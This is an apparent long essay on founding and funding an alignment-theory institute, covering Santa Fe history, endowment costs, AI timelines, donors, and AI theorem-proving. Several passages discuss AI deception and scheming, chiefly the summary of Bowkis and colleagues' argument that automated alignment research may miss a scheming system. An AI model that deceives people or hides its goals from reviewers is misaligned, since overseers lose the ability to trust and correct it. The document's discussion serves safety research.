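Maynard Smith's remark sounds less damning in context. In *economic irreducible complexity*, Harper (1996) quotes a friendly debate in which Maynard Smith told his former student Stuart Kauffman that he could spend a week at Santa Fe without hearing a fact. Kauffman replied, "Now that's a fact!" Harper points out that Maynard Smith kept going to the institute's meetings, which he would hardly have done if he had thought the field worthless.

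Anderson made the best case for the field in 1995, when he introduced a colloquium on complexity at the National Academy of Sciences. He argued, in an extract reproduced in *Laws of complexity are emergent* (2011), that a complex phenomenon can follow laws that do not depend on what it is made of. For example, the theory that explains why some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold also helps explain why liquid helium-3 flows without friction. Agent foundations depends on something similar being true of agents, whether they are made of neurons or computer chips.

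The theory of superconductivity covers a specific effect that physicists can measure, and Anderson didn't think a good principle would work at every level of nature. He told Horgan that he did not believe in a theory of everything. So both men doubted the grandest claims, and they disagreed mainly about what remained without them. Anderson later coined the word "Horganism" for the belief that science has no revolutions left. In a passage that a physics mailing list reproduced as *Horganism*, he complained that this belief had infected the people who hire scientists and fund research. His warning to funders is fair, but it does not answer the charge that Santa Fe's researchers could not say what they were studying.

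### Complexity science since 1995

Researchers still have no unified theory of complex systems, though they have had more success with narrower questions. According to RealKM's *Can engineers and scientists ever master “complexity”?*, Horgan repeated that researchers had never agreed on what complexity is.

One of these is Bagiński's own example. Biologists have known since the 1930s that an animal's energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its weight, so an animal 10,000 times heavier needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. In 1997 Geoffrey West, later Santa Fe's director, and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived this power from the way blood vessels branch to reach every part of the body. Biologists still argue about the derivation and about whether the power is exactly three quarters, but they can argue usefully because they can measure animals' weight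 and energy use.

In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, both then at Santa Fe, published a method for finding tightly connected groups within a network, such as circles of friends. Researchers in many fields now use it or methods derived from it. Girvan and Newman could test it on networks whose groups they already knew.

The computer simulations that Horgan mocked have also survived. An agent-based model is a simulated population in which each person or firm follows its own rules. The political scientist Joshua Epstein told Horgan that such simulations would "fundamentally change the way social science is done". By 2023 researchers were also starting from a known social pattern and letting a computer evolve rules that could produce it. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes the agent-based model as the principal instrument of generative social science, but that field consists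 largely of people who use such models. Most economists and sociologists still work mainly with other methods, so Epstein's prediction has come true only in part.

The Santa Fe Institute's successes suggest that an institute can start before its field has its own standards, if its researchers borrow them from other fields. Biologists could judge West's work without a definition of complexity. Similarly, logicians can already check the proofs in alignment theory, and experimenters could test some of its predictions on language models. Santa Fe also gained from having critics such as Crutchfield and Mitchell on its staff. An alignment institute would benefit from hiring a few people who doubt its main ideas.

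It is much less clear how much credit the Santa Fe Institute deserves. The 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics went to three scientists for work on complex systems, but they had done the central parts of it elsewhere, before the institute opened. Santa Fe also survived, so it may not be typical of institutes that begin before their field has standards. MIRI began that way too, and its leaders have since given up technical research.

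Santa Fe's researchers also had plenty of time. Thirteen years passed between the institute's opening and West's paper, and the wait harmed nobody. An error in the paper would also have done little harm. By contrast, a company that relied on a mistaken theory of honesty might release an AI system that deceives people, believing it had proof that the system was honest.

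## What would an endowed institute cost, and should its money last for ever?

The Santa Fe Institute has about 29 resident faculty and postdoctoral researchers. If an institute for alignment theory had 30, and each cost $400,000 a year including benefits, administration, rent, visitors and computing, it would spend $12 million a year. The size of the fund it needed would depend mostly on how long the donor wanted the money to last.

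An endowment would need about $248 million to pay out $12 million a year for ever at a spending rate of 4.84%, the rate the Institute for Advanced Study budgeted for 2025. At 5% it would need $240 million. Both figures assume that the investments earn at least the spending rate after inflation, so that the fund keeps its value.

A spend-down fund can be much smaller because it spends the original gift as well as the returns. If the institute pays its bills at the end of each year and the fund earns 5% after inflation, T years of work cost 12 × (1 − 1.05⁻ᵀ) / 0.05 million dollars. That is about $93 million for ten years and $52 million for five.

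| How long the money lasts | Fund needed for 30 researchers | What $240 million would pay for instead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $52 million | 139 researchers |
| 10 years | $93 million | 78 researchers |
| 20 years | $150 million | 48 researchers |
| For ever | $240 million | 30 researchers |

In effect, the donor of a perpetual fund pays $93 million for the first ten years and $147 million for everything after that.

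The perpetual fund is also more sensitive to investment returns, which have varied widely at the Institute for Advanced Study. If the alignment institute's investments earned 3% after inflation instead of 5%, and it kept spending $12 million a year, its $240 million would run out in 31 years. To last for ever at 3%, the fund would need $400 million. The ten-year fund would need $102 million instead of $93 million.

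### Is $400,000 per researcher enough?

In the year to June 2025, the Institute for Advanced Study spent $81.1 million on everything except housing and dining, or about $360,000 for each of its roughly 225 professors and members. The year before, when administration cost less, the figure was about $290,000. An institute of thirty researchers on full salaries would cost more per person, because most of the people in these averages are members, who receive about $70,000 each and sometimes stay for only one term.

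The Santa Fe Institute is closer in size. It spent $17.0 million in 2024, or about $590,000 for each resident researcher, though some of that went on its many visitors. At that rate, 30 researchers would cost $17.6 million a year, and funding them permanently would require an endowment of about $350 million.

Salaries would be tight on a budget of $400,000 per researcher. About half of the Princeton institute's costs fall outside its four schools. If the same were true of the new institute, each researcher would have about $200,000 for salary, benefits and travel. In Princeton's School of Mathematics, benefits and payroll taxes add 38% to salaries. At that rate, the new institute could pay a salary of at most $145,000, which is well above the $95,000 the Flatiron Institute offers its fellows but well below the $198,000 Resolution has offered for an operations job.

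AI companies pay far more, although shares make their pay hard to compare with a salary. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts Anthropic's staff at 5,300. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half take part in its share donation programme, and TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock. That averages almost $9 million per participant, counting only what they plan to give away. Early employees probably account for most of it, and they earned it over several years. Even so, no institute could match such pay for 30 people. It would have to hire theorists who wanted freedom or independence more than money, or who had already made their fortunes.

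Computing could add even more to the bill. By the end of August 2026, the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers were each using over $7,000 of coding agents a day, up from around $1,000 at the start of the summer, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). At $7,000 a day for 250 working days, one such user would cost $1.75 million a year, more than four times the $400,000 meant to cover all of a theorist's costs. If three of the institute's 30 theorists worked that way, its budget would rise by 44%. A theorist who mostly reads and tries out definitions would need much less.

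The figure of $400,000 per researcher therefore seems about right for an institute with many junior or visiting researchers and modest computing, and too low for 30 senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each extra $100,000 a year per researcher would add $60 million to the perpetual fund and $23 million to the ten-year one.

### When theory comes too late

A perpetual fund that spends 5% a year spends only a quarter of its starting value in five years. A donor who expected superintelligence after five years would be giving $240 million for 150 researcher-years of useful work, which a $52 million fund could also pay for.

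Let h be the yearly chance that further theory comes too late, either because companies have already built the systems it was meant to make safe or because nobody can change them any more. If this risk stays constant, the chance that theory can still help after t years is e⁻ʰᵗ. With h at 10%, that is 90% after one year, 61% after five and 37% after ten. A donor can multiply each year's spending by this chance to get the expected amount spent while theory can still help.

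If the institute keeps its $240 million for ever and spends $12 million a year, its expected timely spending is 12/h million dollars, or $120 million with h at 10%. If it spends the fund evenly over ten years, it can spend $31.1 million a year, for an expected total of 31.1 × (1 − e⁻¹⁰ʰ)/h million dollars, or $196 million at the same h. But with h at 2%, the expected total is $600 million for the perpetual fund and $282 million for the ten-year fund. Both of these exceed the original gift because unspent money earns returns.

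| Yearly chance of being too late (h) | Kept for ever ($m) | Spent over ten years ($m) | Spent over five years ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 282 | 264 |
| 5% | 240 | 245 | 245 |
| 10% | 120 | 196 | 218 |
| 20% | 60 | 134 | 175 |
| 40% | 30 | 76 | 120 |

A dollar left in the fund for a year grows to $1.05 after inflation, but its chance of paying for timely work shrinks by a factor of e⁻ʰ. These effects cancel out when eʰ = 1.05, which puts h at 4.9%. A shorter fund does better if h is higher than that, whatever the fund's exact length, and a longer fund does better if h is lower.

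This calculation treats every researcher-year as equally useful. Early years might be more useful because the first theorists choose the questions and train their successors, or later years might be, because theorists will know by then which ideas have failed. The calculation also assumes that spending stays level and that an institute can always find enough people to hire. The second assumption is doubtful if the fund has to employ 78 theorists at once, and more so if it has to employ 139.

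Suppose that doubling the staff produces only 50% more useful research, because the best people join first. With h at 10%, the ten-year fund would still do better than the perpetual one, but by about 10% instead of more than 60%. The five-year fund would do slightly worse than the perpetual one. The ten-year fund would beat the perpetual one only if h were above about 8.5%, so a donor would need to be much more worried about time before choosing it.

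### What forecasters expect

Nobody forecasts h directly, but people forecast when AI will outperform human experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked about a system on sale to the public that could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, had a median of 2047.

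Adjusted for the 80%, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An h of about 2% fits all three fairly well, so a donor who took the panel's dates as the deadline for theory would make the institute's money last for ever.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would give the opposite advice. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible as early as 2027. The main reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which included solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research is full of the kind of well-defined problems that current systems solve best, and that AI companies need working methods more than new theories.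 There is already some evidence of a speed-up. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

Some AI researchers are at least as worried as Patel. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development until it surpasses every human expert, happens before 2029. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could arrive within a year unless companies slow down.

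| Forecaster | Forecast | Constant h that would fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | 40% by 2050 | about 2% |
| Erdil | About 20% before 2029 | about 11% |
| Patel | By 2030, taken as only an even chance | about 17% |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% before 2029 | over 30% |
| Christiano | One in three within a year | about 40% |

None of these events marks exactly when theory becomes useless. That could happen earlier, because a company has to learn of a result and adopt it before training the system it applies to. The panel's definition also describes a product on sale at a reasonable price, which might come well after a laboratory builds the first such system. Both are reasons to set h above 2%. But people may still be able to make corrections once very capable systems exist, and theory would then keep some of its value.

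The panel's answers are also older than most of the others, and came before AI solved the Millennium Prize problem that helped change Patel's mind. The panel was too cautious on at least one shorter-term forecast. Its median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

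But a donor should be careful about choosing a schedule based on the latest alarming forecast. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and one of those colleagues, Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from forecasters who revise their estimates regularly, reports another small move towards earlier dates. Patel changed position within about three months. The risk also need not stay constant. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which corresponds to an h of about 5% over the whole period, less than half the rate in the table for the next two years. At 5%, a donor would have little reason to prefer one schedule to another.

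### The case for patience

A donor who is unsure about h should average the amounts each fund would spend in time, rather than the values of h. Suppose the donor thinks that 2% and 40% are equally likely. The perpetual fund would spend $600 million in time in the first case and $30 million in the second, for an average of $315 million, compared with $179 million for the ten-year fund. Averaging h instead gives 21%, which seems to call for spending quickly. The slow case accounts for nearly all of the difference between the funds, because no schedule spends much in time if AI comes very soon.

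A new institute would also need several years to hire people and get results; logical induction took about three years. If every piece of research takes three years to become useful, its value falls by 70% when h is 40%, but by only 6% when h is 2%, under any schedule. This is another reason for an institute to prepare mainly for the slower scenario.

The weakness of this argument is that even with h at 2%, the perpetual fund takes 32 years to overtake the ten-year fund in expected timely spending, and half of its $600 million comes after year 35. By then governments and universities may be paying for alignment theory themselves, and the institute may have become dull or moved on to another subject. A donor who counted only the first 30 years would prefer the ten-year fund even on the expert panel's forecast, though only by $282 million to $271 million. The perpetual institute would also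 still have its $240 million at the end of those 30 years.

A more immediate advantage of patience is that the institute can hire slowly. Resolution lists a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found organisations as one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment. An institute that had to fill 78 posts in its first year would hire people it would otherwise turn down, and draw good researchers away from groups already doing useful work. Flexner wanted the Institute for Advanced Study to be able to wait for the right people. An institute with a perpetual fund can also wait, and it loses nothing by filling only five posts at first.

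A bad appointment can do more lasting harm at a perpetual institute, however, because the researcher may stay until retirement. At a ten-year institute, every post ends when the money runs out, including those held by good researchers. A theorist who joined in the first year would have a decade to work on a hard problem, longer than any fellowship now open to newcomers in the field. One who joined in the eighth year would have less time than a Flatiron fellow and would have to start looking for another job almost at once.

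Trustees can decide to spend faster later, but they can't recover money they have already spent. This favours starting slowly while forecasts are so unstable, provided that the donor lets the trustees change the spending rate. A gift that the institute must preserve permanently, like $406 million of the endowment in Princeton, would prevent them from spending it faster if h rose to 20%. Trustees might also want to slow down. Christiano has called for a pause in frontier AI development until security and alignment catch up, and a pause that worked would lower h and make a long-lasting fund more useful.

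### Who could pay

The donors most likely to care about alignment theory often expect powerful AI soonest, so they have the least reason to endow anything for ever. They have enough money. AsiaOne cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. The institute's $12 million would be about 0.03% of that. But much of the money is in shares that their owners cannot sell yet, or in pledges they can withdraw.

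Coefficient Giving is the most obvious candidate to fund an endowment because it already pays for most of the new work. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, or a little over $600 million a year. A $240 million endowment would take more than a third of an average year's giving, for one institute in one small field. Its grant of up to $160 million to Resolution shows that it will spend on that scale, but Resolution plans to use the money quickly. If Coefficient Giving paid for the endowment too, alignment theory would at first depend even more on one funder's judgement, but it would depend on it less afterwards because the funder could not take the gift back if it changed its mind.

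Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who founded Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. They haven't named the nonprofit. The transfer removes one motive for favouring Anthropic, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's success.

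#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), these assets were about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of its shares. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year, an average of around $200,000 each.

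The foundation has since sped up its spending. In March 2026 it was starting to use its new resources, according to Taylor's (2026) *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 as an early part of a $25 billion commitment, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It is therefore keeping its promise so far, though it had not yet paid out all the money it had approved.

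Most of the programme is about subjects other than alignment theory. Fortune (2026) lists life science and health research, and the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. The best opening for alignment theory is a programme on "AI resilience", which covers child safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Foundation* reports that the work on model safety includes independent evaluations, standards and "foundational research". An institute for alignment theory would fit that description. A $240 million endowment would be less than 0.15% of the foundation's assets but nearly a quarter of the 2026 budget.

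#### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price of $83 a share, the pledge would be worth $112 billion. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the same pledge at the last private share price. The higher offer price raised its value by about 40%.

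The pledge isn't legally binding. Anthropic's flotation filing describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. A lock-up also bars them from selling most of their shares, possibly until November 2027. A director could reasonably ask them for money now, but could not responsibly hire 30 people based only on a promise.

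Money from the staff could arrive sooner. For each share an employee donates, Anthropic adds three if the employee joined early enough and one if they are newer. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. After that, some of the gifts will sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors take a tax deduction now and recommend grants later. American law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a minimum each year, so the money could stay there for years. But Adam Nash, who runs a company that provides these accounts, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations. If about 30 employees each gave $2 million with a three-to-one match, they could endow the whole institute.

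Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has announced no timetable for spending the money, and the fund may not cover alignment theory. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company says it does its AI safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its examples for the fund are large gifts to established nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. The best reason for having an outside institute is to do work that is too slow or too awkward for a company, and an institute would have to make that argument to get money from the fund.

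Past giving is a reason for some caution about all these promises. The historian Benjamin Soskis told reporters that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors give more quickly.

### Taking money from AI companies

A donor with an interest in an AI company could influence an institute without asking for a particular result. The donor might help to choose the first director, restrict the gift to a favourite approach, or sit on the board that sets the director's pay. Researchers who hoped for a second gift might also hesitate to publish results that reflected badly on the donor's company.

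The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the foundation's chair, confirms that the nonprofit still controls the company. If a theorist proved that OpenAI's main safety method could not work, the news might reduce the value of almost everything the foundation owns. The foundation's stated purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, so its board ought to welcome the proof, but the theorist would be relying on the board to put that purpose ahead of the share price.

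An endowment protects an institute from a donor's influence better than yearly grants from the same donor, because nobody can threaten to stop money that the institute already has. It only works if the donor hands over the whole sum at the start, without getting a seat on the board or a veto over the director. A donor who pledged $24 million a year for ten years would still have plenty of influence in year nine. Raising money from the owners of several rival companies would also help, since none of them could do much damage by leaving.

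The institute would then have to decide what to do with any shares it received. Anthropic's stock fell by 8.5% on its second day of trading. If the institute had held its whole $240 million endowment in that stock, it would have lost about $20 million that day, more than its budget for a year and a half.

One respectable argument for keeping some of the shares is that they will probably rise if AI advances faster than investors expect, which is also when theorists would have the least time left. The institute would then have more money when it needed to hire faster. If AI advanced more slowly than expected, the shares would fall, but the institute would have longer to do its work. But a serious accident or a sudden new law could make the shares collapse when alignment research was most urgent. The trustees would also be hoping for the success of companies their own researchers might need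 to criticise.

Selling the shares and buying a broad range of investments would remove most of this exposure, but not all of it, because AI companies now make up so much of the market. Canelakes reported that the Nasdaq index rose by about 6% on 23 November, when Nvidia, the chipmaker, reinstated its chief executive. Any ordinary fund of American shares would have moved with it. Trustees who wanted the institute's income to be independent of AI would have to own more bonds and foreign shares, and accept that they might earn less than 5%.

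Donors have given this much, without conditions, to people they trusted. In 2023 the Simons Foundation and its international arm gave an unrestricted $500 million to Stony Brook University's endowment, about twice what the alignment institute would need, and New York State promised to add a dollar for every two. But Jim Simons had run the university's mathematics department from 1968, and he and his wife Marilyn, a Stony Brook graduate, had been giving to the university since 1983, starting with $750. If Anthropic's founders made their first gift to an alignment institute now and also waited 40 years to make the large one, it would arrive around 2066.

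## What would human theorists do when AI systems can prove theorems?

An institute that pays $400,000 a year for each theorist should know how much of the job AI systems could do more cheaply. Part of the job is proving theorems, and AI has become "remarkably good" at that, according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). But alignment theorists mostly argue about whether a proof is about the right thing, which a better theorem-prover does not settle.

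### How people and AI systems divided the work in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a $1 million prize for determining whether the equations can break down, with the speed of a smoothly moving fluid becoming infinite. The prize problem allows an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller, if the force is smooth, according to Quanta Magazine, which the Simons Foundation supports. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the equations can break down under such a force. It used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

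Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year with AI tools from both companies. They made their own breakthrough on 15 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Buckmaster has complained about OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI denies all the allegations. Whoever is right, people had found the approach before the model finished the proof.

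The 3-SAT problem asks whether any way of setting n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method sometimes needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Cook (2026) claims to refute this in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

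OpenAI and Anthropic released separate refutations in late October. Anthropic's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), describes a method whose running-time exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and most of the paper's text is AI-generated. Anthropic posted the paper on Hexagon, a new site that requires contributors to disclose how much of their paper they understand, and answered "some parts".

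The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on one line. If it is true, the number of primes below x always stays close to a known estimate. Over the summer, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try seriously to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic.

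Alpöge and Claude proved the whole Riemann hypothesis in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching setting in the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. To count primes up to X, Claude proposed chaining together √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, a number Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline covers six weeks, starting with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October.

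According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, this proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. This one case cannot show how much the guide mattered, because Claude may also have improved between the summer and November.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. His attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument made no sense and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Number theorists therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but most cannot yet explain why.

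### What a proof checker leaves open

Checking the Riemann proof took about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities describe the process in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. Sutherland ran some of the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The communities also had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar. This was fairly easy because experts had already agreed on how to state the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

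Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The two-line version is false because it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

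Nobody could prove that false version, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard that a computer had checked the paper might easily have assumed so.

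Another system, from the company Axiom, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked the hardest ones. By far the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is decent evidence because mathematicians already believed the theorem, so a wrong definition would probably have blocked the proof.

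Alignment theorists have no such check. An AI system might prove that a training method produces honest systems only because the definition of "honest" is so weak.

Someone also has to choose the question. In July, Alpöge used a Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. Mathew could suggest it because mathematicians have long lists of precise, unsolved problems that they agree are important, while alignment theory has few such problems.

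The history of logical induction gives a rough idea of how much time an AI theorem-prover would have saved. A good one might have saved most of the year Garrabrant spent on the Benford test and on tidying the final theory, and shown much sooner that the conjecture of 2013 was a dead end. But the core of the proof took only a day once Garrabrant had noticed the right condition. Faster proofs would have let him try more definitions, but he would still have had to recognise the good one.

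### Posts or computing

The $400,000 for one theorist would pay for 57 days of AI agents at $7,000 a day, the rate of the heaviest AI users at OpenAI. Whether an institute should give up the theorist depends on how many well-posed questions it has waiting. Resolution mentions one existing source of such questions, research on heuristic arguments, which aims to explain what models have learned and has produced a stream of conjectures in complexity theory. Agents could start on those at once. They would have much less to do for a group that is still arguing about what a goal is.

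A computing budget is also easier to change than a permanent post, which fixes spending for decades. An institute can double its computing budget when a better model comes out and halve it the next year. But the director will not learn from AI agents that a whole line of research is aimed at the wrong problem unless somebody asks them, and the director would then have to judge the answer. An institute that funded only computing would still need a few people able to make that judgment.

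### Resolution's case for theory

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which it says will take a lot of computing. It also argues that theory makes automation work better. AI systems can produce far more apparent progress than people can examine, and experiments and proofs are two ways to screen out false progress. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

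A second filter can raise the share of good ideas among those that survive. Suppose, for illustration, that agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. An experimental test passes 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, leaving 90 good and 180 bad, so only a third of the survivors are good. If a theoretical test has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, 81 good and 36 bad ideas survive both tests, and more than two thirds are good. But if the same bad ideas pass both tests, the second test removes none of the 180 that remain.

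Resolution hopes for guarantees that a training method reduces the risk of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough time and data and certain assumptions about training. It does not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe. Companies could then change their methods to fit the assumptions more closely. The assumptions will never hold exactly, so even with a perfect proof, researchers would still have something to test by experiment. The founders also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers.

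### The case against relying on automated research

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a company could carefully follow a plan of this kind and still convince itself that a dangerous system is safe. Their argument has five steps.

1. Automated alignment research has to produce a trustworthy estimate of the chance that the next AI system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
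2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it is not safe to release the system and see what it does. Researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in an experiment, judge how much the result shows, and combine it with other results.
3. People make systematic mistakes in these judgements. AI systems that learn from people's approval will make them too.
4. The AI systems' mistakes will be harder to catch. Training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss, copies of one model tend to go wrong together, and some arguments may be beyond any human reader.
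5. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. In alignment, the later result could be the release of a system that causes a catastrophe.

This can all happen without an AI system sabotaging the research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next system is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail. Two filters that make the same mistakes have the same problem on a smaller scale.

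Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, helped found Resolution a month later. In its launch announcement, Resolution cites the paper and acknowledges that automation may not work in time. The founders therefore largely accept the argument against their bet, but they expect theory to help more than a pessimistic reader would. A proof helps most with the fourth step, because a computer can check an argument that no human can follow. It helps little with the second, because someone must still decide whether the theorem's assumptions describe the real system.

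Bowkis and colleagues compare the human researchers in a mostly automated programme to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. The comparison is worrying because Open Philanthropy struggled to judge just five of MIRI's results in 2016. Reviewers of automated research might receive hundreds of papers at once, as mathematicians did in October.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found a related weakness. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A theorist with those habits might have spent years polishing Garrabrant's proposal of 2013. Epoch's tasks were not alignment theory, though, and a score from one month is weak evidence about next year's models.

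### Pointless, more valuable, or useful for a few years

Kit Yates, a mathematician and writer, thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work (Yates (2026), *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Someone who agreed might conclude that a human theory institute is already pointless, or will be by the time it hires anyone. If AI systems can work out the consequences of a hundred definitions in an afternoon, they might not need much taste in choosing definitions.

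The weakness of this view is that the systems have shown their ability on questions that people had already made precise, in one case 167 years ago. And working through a hundred definitions of honesty helps only if someone can tell which of their consequences are acceptable.

The opposite view is that human judgement becomes more valuable when AI makes proofs easy to produce, because there are more proofs to judge. Some mathematicians already do this kind of work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called the implications "staggering". David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, told the magazine that an author also takes responsibility for a result and answers questions about it, and that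 a language model cannot fill all these roles. An institute outside the AI companies could do the same for claims about safety. Its staff would have biases too, but probably not all the same ones as the models.

This view assumes that alignment theorists have good judgement, which is much less certain than its scarcity. Greater demand for their judgement would not improve it. Number theorists develop judgement by seeing which ideas lead to proofs, but alignment theorists rarely get such clear feedback. Bowkis and colleagues describe human judgement on such questions as systematically flawed.

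A third possibility is that theorists will be very useful for a few years and then much less so. Resolution plans to give its experts many chances to exercise their judgement, and to collect data on those judgements so that models can learn from them. If that works, the theorists will be training their replacements. Nobody can say how long that would take, and such forecasts have a poor record. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that in July forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s.

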